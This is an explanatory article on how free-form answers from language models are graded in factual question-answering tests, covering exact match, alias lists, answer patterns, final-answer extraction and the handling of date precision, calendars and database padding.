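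As a grader, GPT-4 made a few errors that exact match could never make. It rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the answer to a question about who sang on a record, although that name was among the reference answers. For two other answers, it responded, "No, the candidate is correct". Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that there was no substitute for human evaluation at the time. That was a reasonable conclusion about the graders of early 2023, but later graders need to be tested separately.

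### How firm the human verdicts are

All these error rates take people's judgements as the truth. The judgements came from different procedures, and the people did not always agree.

| Study | Graders | What they worked from | Agreement between two graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Three annotators per answer | Question and answer, with web search | 85.7% on "definitely correct" or not |
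| Kamalloo and colleagues | The paper's authors | Question and answer, with a search engine | 86.4% |
| Adlakha and colleagues | Hired graduate students | Question, reference and answer | 92.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | The paper's authors | Question, references and answer | 95.5% to 96.8% on Natural Questions |

This much disagreement can't account for the main result. Even if all 202 disputed answers in Kamalloo and colleagues' study had been among the 493, and the third annotator had been wrong about every one, both of the first two annotators would still have accepted 291 of the rejected answers.

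Graders agreed more often when they could see the reference answer, partly because it clarifies what an unclear question means, but the two studies also used different questions. Wang and colleagues had removed questions whose answers change over time. Such questions, along with ambiguous ones and requests for lists, were a common source of disagreement among Kamalloo and colleagues' graders.

Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accurate grading, since a reference can lead two graders to the same mistake. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question about where the greasers, a gang in the novel *The Outsiders*, live. The reference was "Tulsa, Oklahoma". Their annotators marked "the East Side of town" incorrect, yet they accepted a response that named Tulsa and then placed the gang on the East Side. The rejected answer was therefore true, and more precise than the reference.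 A grader with a search engine and no reference might well have accepted it.

Raters who search for evidence can find support for a wrong answer. Min and colleagues describe a question about the largest US military installation for which "Fort Hood" was factually wrong, but a sentence in Wikipedia supported it. Some raters called the answer possibly correct.

How often people overturn a failure also depends on the written rules they follow. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, "1840s" is a correct answer to the question of when people first used the term "social justice", and "Canada" is a correct answer to where a programme was filmed. If the question requires a full date, every part of the date has to be right. A spelling mistake makes an answer incorrect, and so does giving one name when the question asks for four. Graders judge only the direct answer and ignore errors in any explanation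 that follows.

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gave its human graders a stricter rule, which was to accept an answer with a different format or specificity only if it contained everything in the reference. Under that rule, many of the granularity cases among the 493 would no longer count as false failures.

In the contest data, how often people overturned an exact-match failure depended heavily on how lenient the scoring was. When Min and colleagues also counted answers that were only possibly correct, UnitedQA's score rose to 78.1%, which doubled its gain over exact match from about 12 points to 24. Raters disagreed on ambiguous questions such as who has the most Super Bowl rings, which could be answered with a player or a team. The three raters gave three different ratings to "Pittsburgh Steelers", and two of them rated "Tom Brady" definitely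 correct, even though two coaches have more rings than he does. On the half of the questions that no rater found ambiguous, counting possibly correct answers raised UnitedQA's score by only three points, from 78.2% to 81.2%.

Another weakness is that authors graded the answers in two of the four studies, knowing what they expected to find. Kamalloo and colleagues hid the systems' names, which helps, but InstructGPT was probably still recognizable because it wrote full sentences among short phrases. Wang and colleagues assigned one annotator to GPT-4, another to Bing Chat and a third to the remaining systems, so differences in the systems' human scores may partly reflect differences between annotators. Still, the students hired by Adlakha and colleagues found an acceptance rate about as low as the one for zero-shot InstructGPT, so bias among authors is unlikely to be the main explanation.

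### Newer studies

Researchers still compare string matching with human judgement, but the 2025 and 2026 studies described here do not repeat these measurements on current models.

*Assessing Reliability of BERT-Based Models on Question Answering Tasks* (Yadav, Harjule and colleagues, 2026) comes closest in method, but it tests two models from 2019 that copy their answers from a passage. Three annotators re-examined answers that exact match had rejected. By majority vote, they judged 45.8% of RoBERTa's rejected answers and 39.3% of DistilBERT's to be correct, and a further 6.5% and 8.4% to be partially correct. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 107 answers per model, which would give the figures for correct answers a margin of error of nearly ten points.

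Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, graded 1,288 answers from eight open models, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Exact match correlated with the human verdicts at only 0.22, and token F1 at 0.40. However, a correlation doesn't give the share of rejections that were mistaken. The sample also seems unusual, because it contained no exact matches from the largest Llama model, although that model scored 61% on exact match on one of the four datasets. Two authors did the grading, one per question, and they discarded 39 of the 200 sampled questions because the reference answer was incorrect.

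For its own evaluations, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) collected 1,200 human judgements of answers from three open models to compare pattern-based extraction with a model grader. The answers were letters in multiple-choice tests or numbers in mathematics problems. Since a letter can't be paraphrased, the comparison mainly tests how well each method finds the answer in the response.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tested the most recent models on *ListQA*, where each answer is a list of three to ten facts. People graded 3,313 list items written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and a Qwen 3.5 model. A model grader agreed with them on 92.8% of the items, and a simple threshold on word overlap agreed on 89.3%. The small gap suggests that overlap works fairly well for short items in a prescribed format. But Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran did not test exact match, and people judged most of the items incorrect,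 which makes high agreement easier to reach.

The old rates can't be applied directly to current models, even with the same grader, because the rate depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, the grader rejects 10 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, and people would overturn 17% of the rejections. If a better model answers 90 correctly, the grader rejects 18 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and people would overturn 64%. Prompts that get models to give bare answers lower the overturn rate, because the grader accepts more of the correct answers.

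## Aliases, patterns and format instructions

Test-makers can keep string comparison and still mark fewer correct answers wrong. They can accept more strings, or they can get the model to write the string they expect. Both approaches take little compute and give repeatable results, and anyone can check a verdict by hand. But they work much better for names than for dates, and some versions mark wrong answers correct.

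### Lists of alternative names

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017), a dataset of 95,000 questions and answers collected from trivia websites, has had such lists from the start. In a sample of 200 answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles, and for answers of this kind the grader also accepts the other names, or aliases, that Wikipedia records. About 4% were numerical and 3% were free text, and for those the grader accepts only the one stored answer.

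In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) used Freebase, a large database of facts about people, places and things, to extend the idea to other datasets. If a reference answer had a Freebase entry, they added every alias in it to the list of accepted answers. For example, a question about Apple's chief executive had only "Timothy Donald Cook" as its reference, and the new list also included "Tim Cook". For TriviaQA, they used the Wikipedia aliases that came with the dataset. They then graded the same system with the old and new lists.

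| Dataset | Answers with aliases | Accepted answers per question | Exact match, old list | Exact match, new list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88% | 1.0, then 14.0 | 49.9% | 54.7% |
| Natural Questions | 72% | 1.7, then 13.0 | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| SQuAD | 32% | 1.0, then 5.6 | 18.9% | 19.6% |

Adding aliases made the answer lists for Natural Questions more than seven times as long but raised the score by only 1.5 points. When Kamalloo and colleagues had people re-grade the answers of DPR, a similar system, its score rose by 12.9 points. The samples differ, but aliases seem to recover only a small part of the rejected answers that people would accept. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, aliases from Freebase added 2.4 points and those from Wikipedia added 4.8.

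Si and colleagues checked 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset and judged 145 of the 150 correct. Of the other five, they judged two wrong and two debatable, and one belonged to a faulty question. One debatable answer was "Rufus" for "Rufus and Chaka Khan" (Khan was the band's singer).

Still, an alias list doesn't take the question into account, so it can include wrong answers. One SQuAD question asks for the nickname of Everton football club, and the reference is "the people's club". The aliases include "Everton F. C.", so a response that repeated the club's name would pass. Another question asks in which French city a torch relay started, and the aliases for "Paris" include "France". A bad alias affects the score only if a model gives it as an answer, which may be why so few turned up in the check.

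Taking aliases from a database such as Freebase does little for dates, numbers and phrases, because these databases mostly have entries for things with names. Kamalloo and colleagues note this problem for numbers and common phrases, and add that even an answer with an entry may be spelled differently in the database. Freebase did have an entry for the number 3, with the alias "III". For a question about how many phyla a study had reclassified, that alias wrongly matched a passage about the "APG III system" of plant classification.

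For "July 4, 1960", a program could generate "4 July 1960" and "1960-07-04" without any database. But "1960" gives only the year, so someone would have to decide that the year is enough and add it to the list of accepted answers by hand.

A long alias list doesn't help when the model answers in a sentence. *CLEV* (2025) studied graders for free-form answers, using datasets that include TriviaQA with its aliases. Exact match almost never accepted a wrong answer, but in 17.0% to 34.7% of its verdicts it marked a correct answer wrong.

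Responses from several models can show where a list of accepted answers has gaps. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of knowledge about early literacy teaching, reports that many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which was not on the list. A person still has to check such answers, since models can also share a misconception.

### Answer patterns and the four TREC grades

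A test-maker can describe the acceptable answers with a regular expression, a pattern that a program can match against text, instead of listing every one. The organisers of the TREC contests published such patterns, but people gave the official grades. *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* (Lin, 2005) describes the procedure. A system returned an answer with a document meant to support it, and an assessor gave the pair one of four grades. The examples here apply these grades to the flag question.

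| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Exactly the information requested, and the document supports it | "July 4, 1960", with an article about the new flag |
| Inexact | The answer has extraneous words | "July 4, 1960, at Fort McHenry", with the same article |
| Unsupported | The answer is right, but the document doesn't clearly answer the question | "July 4, 1960", with an article about that day's fireworks |
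| Wrong | None of the above | "August 21, 1959" |

A person has to read the document to grade an answer "unsupported". In Lin's example, "Jack Johnson" is the right answer to the question of who the first black heavyweight champion was, but the supporting article says only that Joe Louis was the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson to get near the title.

After each contest, the organisers compiled patterns from the participants' answers to help develop future systems. Researchers widely used the patterns to measure accuracy, though the organisers never meant them for that. Lin found them too strict in some places and too loose in others. He used them to rank the systems that had taken part, and compared this ranking with the official one on a scale where 1 means identical order. The ranking from patterns alone scored 0.82 for the 2002 contest and 0.81 for 2003, below the organisers'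 target of 0.9. The test was favourable to the patterns, because they came from the answers of those same systems.

A stricter method also required the supporting document to be on a list of known relevant ones. A person answered 100 of the 2002 questions by hand from the document collection, and these nearly perfect answers scored only 0.53. Much of the loss probably came from the incomplete document list, so the figure doesn't measure how well patterns work in a test without documents.

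Kamalloo and colleagues measured this more directly, using 444 questions from the 2002 contest in CuratedTREC, a collection that stores its reference answers as patterns. Seven newer systems gave 1,872 distinct answers, and people graded them all. The patterns understated accuracy by an average of 9.9 points, compared with 24 points for exact match on Natural Questions. Patterns account for some of the smaller gap, but the systems and questions also differed. The makers of CuratedTREC had removed ambiguous and outdated questions.

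The remaining shortfall was large enough to change which system ranked first. When the patterns were used for grading, the best system was LCCmain2002, a contest entry from twenty years earlier, with 88.1%. When people graded the answers, both versions of InstructGPT beat it, by 1.9 and 2.9 points. CuratedTREC's patterns probably still reflected the contestants' wording, which would have given the older system an advantage.

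### A pattern for the flag question

Here is a small pattern for the reference "July 4, 1960":

`(July 4(th)?|4(th)?( of)? July),? 1960`

The vertical bar separates alternatives, and a question mark makes whatever comes just before it optional. The program looks for a match anywhere in the response.

| Response | Pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "4 July 1960" | Accepts | Right |
| "July 4th, 1960" | Accepts | Right |
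| "The flag gained its 50th star on July 4, 1960, after Hawaii became a state in August 1959." | Accepts | Right |
| "July 5, 1960" | Rejects | Right |
| "1960-07-04" | Rejects | False failure |
| "The Fourth of July, 1960" | Rejects | False failure |
| "1960" | Rejects | False failure, if a year is enough |
| "Not July 4, 1960, but August 21, 1959" | Accepts | False pass |
| "July 4, 1959, or July 4, 1960" | Accepts | False pass, since it doesn't settle on a date |
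| "14 July 1960" | Accepts | False pass |

The last error occurs because the pattern matches the "4 July 1960" inside "14 July 1960". Requiring a word boundary before the date fixes this, and adding two alternatives to the pattern would cover "1960-07-04" and "Fourth".

Accepting the bare year is harder. If "1960" is added as an alternative, the pattern also accepts "July 5, 1960" and "in the 1960s", because both contain those digits. The test-maker could accept the year only when it is the whole response, but that would reject "It was in 1960". No list of date formats helps with the denial or the two guesses, because both responses contain the correct date in a valid format.

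### Searching for the reference inside the response

The simplest pattern is the reference answer itself, matched anywhere in the response. If the reference is "1995", this substring search accepts "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", but also "not 1995" and "1993, 1994 or 1995".

Searching a response for the reference string still rejects many correct answers. The search by Wang and colleagues rejected a sentence containing "September 8, 2010" because the reference was "8 September 2010". It scored their four language-model systems 14.5 to 17.0 points below human grading on Natural Questions, and 7.4 to 8.1 points below on TriviaQA. The gap is probably smaller on TriviaQA partly because of its aliases, since a longer list of accepted answers helps a search just as it helps exact match.

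Small details of the search affect what gets through:

- **Whole words.** A search for "1960" as a whole word no longer accepts "1960s". Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, matched whole words in a study of how models respond to challenges from users. The rule still credits "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the reference is Hopper. Tran therefore had a language model read the long answers of one model in full, and screened the others with a pattern for negations.
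- **Direction.** Some graders also accept a response if the reference contains it. With "July 4, 1960" as the reference, this lets in "1960", but also "July" and "4". *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) includes a test of this rule on 35,821 questions with a small Llama model. 457 answers passed only because the reference contained them, and without the rule the average score fell from 37.7% to 36.2%.
- **Length.** Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, counted a partial match in some of their runs only if the contained string had more than three characters. This stops a stray "4" from matching, though "July" has four letters and would still pass.

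False passes may be rare when models answer honestly and briefly, as in Wang and colleagues' data. But a developer who trains or prompts a model to score well on such a test has a reason to encourage long lists of guesses, unless the test restricts the response.

### Telling the model how to answer

A prompt can show the model what a good answer looks like. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, 64 worked examples nearly tripled InstructGPT's exact-match score. A prompt can also state the required format. With the instruction "Answer with a year only", the reference answer to the flag question becomes "1960", and almost any model that knows the year will write exactly that.

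*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a test for AI assistants that browse the web and read files, relies on format instructions. Each of its 466 questions has one short correct answer. The prompt lets the model explain its work, but the response must end with "FINAL ANSWER:" followed by a number, as few words as possible, or a comma-separated list. Unless the question says otherwise, numbers must have no thousands separators or units, and text must have no articles or abbreviations.

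The grader compares only the final answer field with the stored answer. It first cleans up the response according to whether the stored answer is a number, a string or a list, then requires a near-exact match. In one example, the model's answer passes even though it includes a dollar sign, which the prompt forbids. Grading only the final field also prevents some false passes. A correct date that the model considered and rejected in its reasoning doesn't count, and "1959 or 1960" fails because it doesn't match the stored string.

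Some questions have their own format rules. One asks how far an ice cream's butterfat content is from the US standard and requires a plus or minus sign and one decimal place, so the stored answer is "+4.6". Another requires an astronaut's surname, a semicolon and a number of minutes with commas as thousands separators. Its stored answer is "White; 5876", without the comma, so a literal comparison would mark the correctly formatted "White; 5,876" wrong.

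Requiring each question to have a single correct answer moves much of the work from grading to question-writing. Two further annotators independently answered each GAIA question, and only 68% of the questions could be kept unchanged. Mialon and colleagues estimate two hours of work per question and concede that some questions seem unnatural because of the detail needed to ensure a single answer.

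They also report that models at the level of GPT-4 easily followed the format, but they give no figure. Later results allow a rough check. In June 2025 the leading system on GAIA's validation questions scored 87.88%, according to *Memento* (2025), the paper that introduced it, so the grader can have wrongly failed that system on at most about 12% of the questions. *DAGent* (2026) instead uses a language model to judge whether GAIA answers are equivalent, to keep the scoring consistent with other tests.

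A stricter solution is to offer the model a fixed set of answers. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, originally had eleven items with free-text answers. Exact match rejected "the entire limb" because the stored answer was "entire_limb". The developers replaced the free text with fields that allow only certain values. This removed the wording problem but raised the chance of a correct guess on those fields from zero to between 1.3% and 25%.

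### Strict and flexible extraction

A final-answer field is useful only if the scoring program can find it. lm-evaluation-harness has two extraction rules for GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The strict rule looks for a number after a set marker, which is either four hash signs or the words "The answer is", depending on the version of the task. The flexible rule takes the last number in the response. Under either rule, the harness then compares the extracted number with the reference.

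The choice of extraction method can affect a score more than the choice of model. In *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper on compressing text for language models, the unmodified Phi-3.5-mini scores 37% with strict extraction and 75% with flexible extraction, because about half of its correct answers lack the marker that strict extraction requires.

The flexible rule can fail because the last number may not be the answer. In the same paper, a larger model with 14 billion parameters scored 66% with the strict rule but only 49% with the last-number rule, because 275 of its 1,319 responses had a form that the last-number rule couldn't handle. The researchers settled on taking the number after the marker if there is one, and otherwise the last number, which gave a score of 70%.

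*vSkipper* (2026), on a method for running models faster, shows how the choice between strict and flexible extraction can reverse a result. The modified model ended its responses with a line such as "Confidence: 95%", so flexible extraction returned 95 and the model scored 5.5 points below the original. The original model left out the marker or wrote something unexpected after it in about a fifth of its responses, so strict extraction found no answer in them and the modified model scored 5.3 points higher. These researchers also chose the combined rule.

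Having people extract the answers gives a better idea of what such rules miss. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K. Claude 3 Opus scored 82.5% when the last number in each response was taken as the answer, and 95.2% when people picked out the answers. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 89.8% to 95.1%. Most of the extraction errors came from extra information after the answer, and a few from mismatches such as "24.0" against "24".

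Developers respond by adding more extraction rules. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists a sequence that tries several markers in turn, then falls back on a number near the end. Another option is to ask the model again. In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models their own finished reasoning, followed by "Answer:", and graded the short reply. On a multiple-choice test, this raised the scores of five models by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each. The method requires a second run of the model, and the new answer sometimes differs from the one the model had already stated, in which case the grade no longer reflects the original response.

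### Whether format should count

A test with format rules measures both whether the model knows the answer and whether it follows instructions. In Oumi, a platform for training models, the code for strict GSM8K extraction includes the comment "this also tests the formatting of the model". Correct formatting can matter to users too. For example, a program that copies a model's answer into a database can't use "115 students" if the field accepts only numbers.

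Marking an answer wrong for its format is reasonable when the prompt states the format and someone would plausibly need it, but that doesn't excuse a parser that contradicts the prompt. In a synthetic test, Pagadala and colleagues gave a model passages that contained the answers, and in half the runs they also put a wrong answer into the conversation. All 800 responses were correct, but the model scored 154 out of 400 without the wrong answer and 0 out of 400 with it. The prompt had asked for a source marker after the answer, and the parser treated the marker as part of the answer, so it failed the responses that followed the instruction. The model added the marker more often when the conversation contained the wrong answer, which made the wrong answer appear to have a strong effect.

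Even when the format is a fair requirement, a single score doesn't show which skill was missing. Someone who saw only the 37% for Phi-3.5-mini would conclude that it was poor at arithmetic. *Robust and Efficient Fine-tuning of LLMs with Bayesian Reparameterization of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) gives both strict and flexible scores to separate reasoning from formatting. This is better than one number, but the difference between the scores doesn't measure formatting alone, because the flexible rule also makes mistakes. Pagadala and colleagues suggest reading a sample of the failed responses, which would have exposed the problem with the source marker at once. Reading a sample of the passes would also expose numbers that the flexible rule matched by luck.

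Evaluators also disagree about what to do when no rule finds an answer. The UK AI Security Institute counts a response without the required answer line as wrong. In the multiple-choice part of *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, a language model tries to read any response that the patterns can't parse, and if that fails, the question is left out of the average. This avoids marking correct answers wrong, but leaving questions out could inflate the score of a model that rambles mainly on the ones it can't answer. The benchmark records which method produced each verdict, so a reader can recalculate the score under the stricter rule.

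## Full dates, years and the precision a question asks for

A pattern can accept both "4 July 1960" and "July 4, 1960", but whether "1960" should also pass depends on how it relates to the full date and on what the question asked. This is easier to decide if we treat each date as a period of time instead of a string. "July 4, 1960" covers one day, "July 1960" covers 31 days and "1960" covers 366.

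### Dates as intervals

Suppose an event happened on a single day, *t*. The reference covers an interval *R* and the model's answer covers an interval *A*. Each is true if its interval contains *t*. The table compares six answers with the reference "July 1960" for the day the 50-star flag became official. The last column uses the actual date, July 4, which a grader with only this reference wouldn't have.

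| Answer | Relation to "July 1960" | Verdict from the reference alone | Actually true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "July 1960" | Equals it | True | Yes |
| "1960" | Contains it (coarser) | True | Yes |
| "July 4, 1960" | Lies inside it (finer) | Undecided | Yes |
| "July 19, 1960" | Lies inside it (finer) | Undecided | No |
| "The week of June 27, 1960" | Overlaps it | Undecided | No |
| "August 1959" | Misses it | False | No |

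A coarser answer has to be true, because an interval that contains all of *R* also contains *t*. But "1960" is incomplete if the question asked for the month. A finer answer implies the reference, because anything that happened on July 19, 1960 happened in July 1960. But its extra detail may be false, and a grader can't check that detail against the reference. A model that knew only the month and guessed the day would be right about once in 31 tries.

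Partial overlap is less common, because days, months and years nest inside each other. It occurs with weeks, winters (which span two years) and other calendars. For example, the Islamic year 1380 ran from June 1960 to June 1961, so it only partly overlaps "1960".

Evaluators disagree about how to grade answers that are more precise than the reference. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) tested models on the birth and death dates of prominent people, using dates from Wikidata, an open database of facts, as the reference. They accepted a less precise answer if it was true, but marked a more precise one wrong because they couldn't verify the extra detail. They acknowledge that this can reject a correct answer, for instance when historians know the day but Wikidata has only the year.

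In *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised version of OpenAI's SimpleQA test, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach. They instruct their model grader to ignore anything beyond the reference answer unless it contradicts that answer, so "July 19, 1960" would pass against "July 1960". That is reasonable if the question asked only for the month, but less so if the test is meant to measure how often a model states falsehoods, because an answer with an invented day would also pass.

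The analysis also assumes that the event took a single day. For a presidency, the reference interval spans the whole time in office, so "2012" is a poor answer to "When was Obama president?" even though it lies inside 2009–2017. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) uses a model grader that checks the start and end dates separately and returns "Yes", "Half" or "No".

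### How much a coarser answer leaves out

The width of the interval can also show how informative an answer is. Ellinger and Groh give no credit for an interval of 1,000 years and full credit for a single day. Between these, a correct answer with an interval *w* years wide earns

*G* = log(1000 / *w*) / log(1000 × 365)

This gives a correct answer about 0.18 for a century, 0.36 for a decade, 0.54 for a year and 0.73 for a month. A wrong answer scores −1 at any precision, and a response with no answer scores 0. Utility is the average of these scores.

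They also used a program to trim every answer to a fixed precision and measured the effect. With the year as the limit, "April 20, 1991" becomes "1991". For each model they picked the limit that gave the highest utility on the test questions.

| Model | Limit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | Century | 13.84% | 87.11% | 0.03 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Year | 38.36% | 74.53% | 0.15 |
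| Qwen3.5-9B | Year | 61.01% | 83.96% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Year | 50.00% | 83.33% | 0.30 |

Trimming can't make a true date false, so accuracy can only stay the same or rise. Ministral's rose by 36 percentage points. That figure may overstate how often it gave the right year with a wrong day or month, because some of those answers could have been correct to the day and failed only because Wikidata gave just the year.

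A grader that accepts true but coarser answers also needs a minimum precision, as the first row shows. The smallest model, with 1.2 billion parameters, gets only about one date in seven right. Trimming its answers to the century gives it the highest accuracy in the table, although someone asking when a person was born rarely wants to know just the century. Its utility stays near zero.

### A procedure for comparing dates

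A program has to parse dates before it can compare them, and string methods do this badly. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) asked six models to date events from Wikipedia in the form "dd-mm-yyyy", but many responses did not use this format. GPT-4 correctly dated the founding of Reykjavík to "18 August 1786", but both a search for the reference string "18-08-1786" and OpenEval, a grader based on a language model, marked the answer wrong. The classifier BEM was also unreliable when the wording of a date varied.

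A comparison with human judgement on 100 answers from one model, Gemma 2, had suggested that both the string search and OpenEval would be suitable for dates, but Wallat and colleagues found the failures by reading responses, mostly ones that ignored the format. They then wrote their own date comparison using dateutil, a Python library that turns text into dates.

A fuller procedure would also keep track of precision:

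1. Find the date that answers the question. In the sentence about Hawaii from earlier, this is July 4, 1960, not August 1959. Ellinger and Groh's parser uses cue words such as "born" and "died" for this step.
2. Record the year, month and day separately, along with the precision. Leave any part that the response doesn't give empty.
3. Read the required precision from the question. "In what year…?" requires a year and "On what date…?" requires a day. For a bare "when", the test-maker has to set it.
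4. Compare the year, then the month, then the day, and stop at the required precision. If a part differs, the answer is incorrect. If a required part is missing, the answer is incomplete.
5. If the reference itself is less precise than the question requires, send the question to a person.

Here is how the procedure grades six answers when the reference is "July 4, 1960":

| Answer | "On what date…?" | "In what year…?" |
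|---|---|---|
| "4 July 1960" | Correct | Correct |
| "July 1960" | Incomplete | Correct |
| "1960" | Incomplete | Correct |
| "July 5, 1960" | Incorrect | Correct, despite the wrong day |
| "The 1960s" | Incomplete | Incomplete |
| "August 21, 1959" | Incorrect | Incorrect |

A stricter grader could reject "July 5, 1960" even when the question asks only for the year, because the day contradicts the reference. The same answer would pass if the reference were just "1960". Comparing dates only to the precision the question asks for keeps the verdict from depending on extra detail in the reference.

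Step 2 is easy to get wrong because dateutil, by default, fills in a missing month and day from the current date. A grader that parsed the response "1960" this way and compared the result with "July 4, 1960" would accept it if run on July 4 and reject it on any other day.

### Where the comparison breaks down

**Numeric dates.** "03/04/1960" means March 4 to an American reader and April 3 to a British one. Every date with a day from 1 to 12 is ambiguous in this way, except the twelve where the day and month match, such as March 3. That makes 132 ambiguous days a year, or 36%. By default, dateutil parses "03/04/1960" as March 4 but "13/04/1960" as April 13, since there is no thirteenth month, so it can parse two dates from the same model in different orders.

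In *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) present the same questions in several date formats, so they have to handle ambiguous dates. Their reference lists can include both "3 April 2025" and "03/04/2025", and they instruct the model grader to accept any valid reading of an ambiguous date. This avoids marking correct answers wrong, but a model that meant March 4 also passes. Asking the tested model to write the month as a word avoids the ambiguity, as long as it complies.

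A date record with only year, month and day fields can't represent a decade such as "the 1840s". A parser that keeps only the digits would store the year 1840, which would then fail to match a reference of 1848. A separate code for decades lets the program treat the answer as the interval from 1840 to 1849, which contains 1848. "The 1900s" is harder to handle because it can mean a decade or a century.

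Centuries also need agreed boundaries. *undate humanistic dates for computation because reality is frequently inaccurate*, a paper on software for historical dates, asks how a computer can determine whether the 16th century includes 1558. Any sensible definition includes 1558, but definitions differ on 1600. Wikidata's interface follows the strict historical definition, in which the 19th century runs from 1801 to 1900, while many people would put 1900 in the 20th.

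"Late 1960" clearly includes December and excludes March, but September is debatable. Ellinger and Groh's parser handles "early", "mid" and "late" as well as seasons, so it has to set a boundary for each. It counts March 14, 1879 as spring 1879, although astronomical spring began about a week later and it was autumn in the southern hemisphere. They checked the parser on 25 randomly chosen answers and found no errors, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of around 10%.

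Johann Sebastian Bach's birthday is usually given as March 21, 1685, because the church register in Eisenach used the Julian calendar. The Gregorian date is March 31. FactGrid, a database project for historians, notes that people generally copy such dates from documents without converting them. The choice of calendar can change the year for someone born in late December. Isaac Newton was born on December 25, 1642 in the Julian calendar and January 4, 1643 in the Gregorian, so "1642" and "1643" are both defensible answers.

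The best fix is to name the calendar in the question. This matters most for tests that deliberately mix calendars. The test by Bhatia and colleagues includes Islamic and Chinese lunar dates, and *SPAN* (2025) has 37,380 questions about converting dates and festivals between calendars.

**Time zones.** Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon late in the evening of July 20, 1969 in Houston, when it was already July 21 in London. A test-maker who asks for the day has to specify the place or time zone, or accept both dates. A question that asks only for the month or year avoids the problem, unless the event happened close to midnight at the end of a month or year.

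### How Wikidata records precision

Many test-makers take their reference dates from databases, so errors can enter before grading starts. Wikidata stores a date as a timestamp with a separate number for its precision. According to Wikimedia's documentation page *JSON*, 7 means a century, 8 a decade, 9 a year, 10 a month and 11 a day.

A program can't work out a date's precision from the timestamp alone. Wikidata's *Help:Dates* shows a date from the entry on the poet Adam Mickiewicz with the timestamp 1838-01-01 and a precision of 9, which means "1838", not "January 1, 1838". If a test-maker copied the timestamp without the precision, the reference answer would be too specific. On a question that required the full date, "1838" would then count as incomplete and "May 1838" as incorrect, although neither contradicts the original record.

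Wikidata can also write an unknown month and day as zeros, as in 1952-00-00. This is clearer to a person, but Wikimedia warns that some software libraries turn it into something like December 31, 1951. That changes the year, so a correct answer of "1952" fails.

Padding with January 1 has inflated the number of birth dates on that day in Wikidata. In February 2022, Wikidata had 23,879 birth dates on January 1, compared with 10,999 on January 2 and 10,972 on January 3. If birthdays on these three days are about equally common, more than half of the January 1 entries are surplus. Not all of them are mistakes in Wikidata, because some authorities officially register January 1 when they know only the year of birth. But Wikidata also lists two other causes, conversions from other databases and editors entering an exact day when only the year was known, and in those cases the precision number is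 wrong.

Semantic MediaWiki, an extension for storing data in wikis, also pads dates, filling in missing parts with 0 or 1 for its internal calculations. This does no harm as long as the program records the precision separately. A test-maker can catch many padded dates by exporting the precision along with the timestamp and checking every reference answer that falls on January 1 against another source.

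Calendars and time zones are less well covered. Wikidata records whether a date is Julian or Gregorian, but its entry form defaults to Gregorian for dates from 1583 onwards. An editor who copies Bach's birthday from the church register could easily label a Julian date as Gregorian. The time zone field is always zero, and editors usually enter the local date from their source.

### Fixing the precision in the question

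The simplest way to avoid disputes over precision is to state the required precision in the question. This mattered a great deal for SimpleQA, because dates make up 32.8% of its reference answers, or about 1,420 of 4,326. Wei and colleagues told question writers to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". For example, one question asks for the "day, month, and year" in which an album by Carrie Underwood was certified Gold, and the reference answer is "October 23, 2018".

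The rule is part of a broader requirement that every question have a single, indisputable answer. For example, writers couldn't ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm could both be correct. They had to ask "which city" instead. Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to screen the questions for violations, such as missing units or more than one possible answer, and sent the flagged questions back for revision. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and only questions on which the two answers agreed were kept.

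Haas and colleagues still found SimpleQA questions that asked for a month and year, or for a full date, but had reference answers that were too specific or not specific enough. They checked the sources and corrected these answers in SimpleQA Verified. They also reduced the share of date questions so that a model particularly weak on dates would not lose too many points for it.

If a question asks for the month and year and the reference is "October 23, 2018", then "October 2018" is a complete answer, but a grader that looks for everything in the reference will reject it. Instructing the grader to require only the precision the question asks for can prevent this error.

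Suppose the question asks for the full date, but the reference answer is only "October 2018". A grader can't tell whether "October 23, 2018" or "October 9, 2018" is correct, so it must accept both or reject both. It may also accept "October 2018", which doesn't answer the question. No grading instruction can supply the missing day, so someone has to look it up. If the sources give different days, the test-maker can ask for the month instead or drop the question. Haas and colleagues removed questions whose sources pointed to more than one answer.

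### References that say more than the question asks

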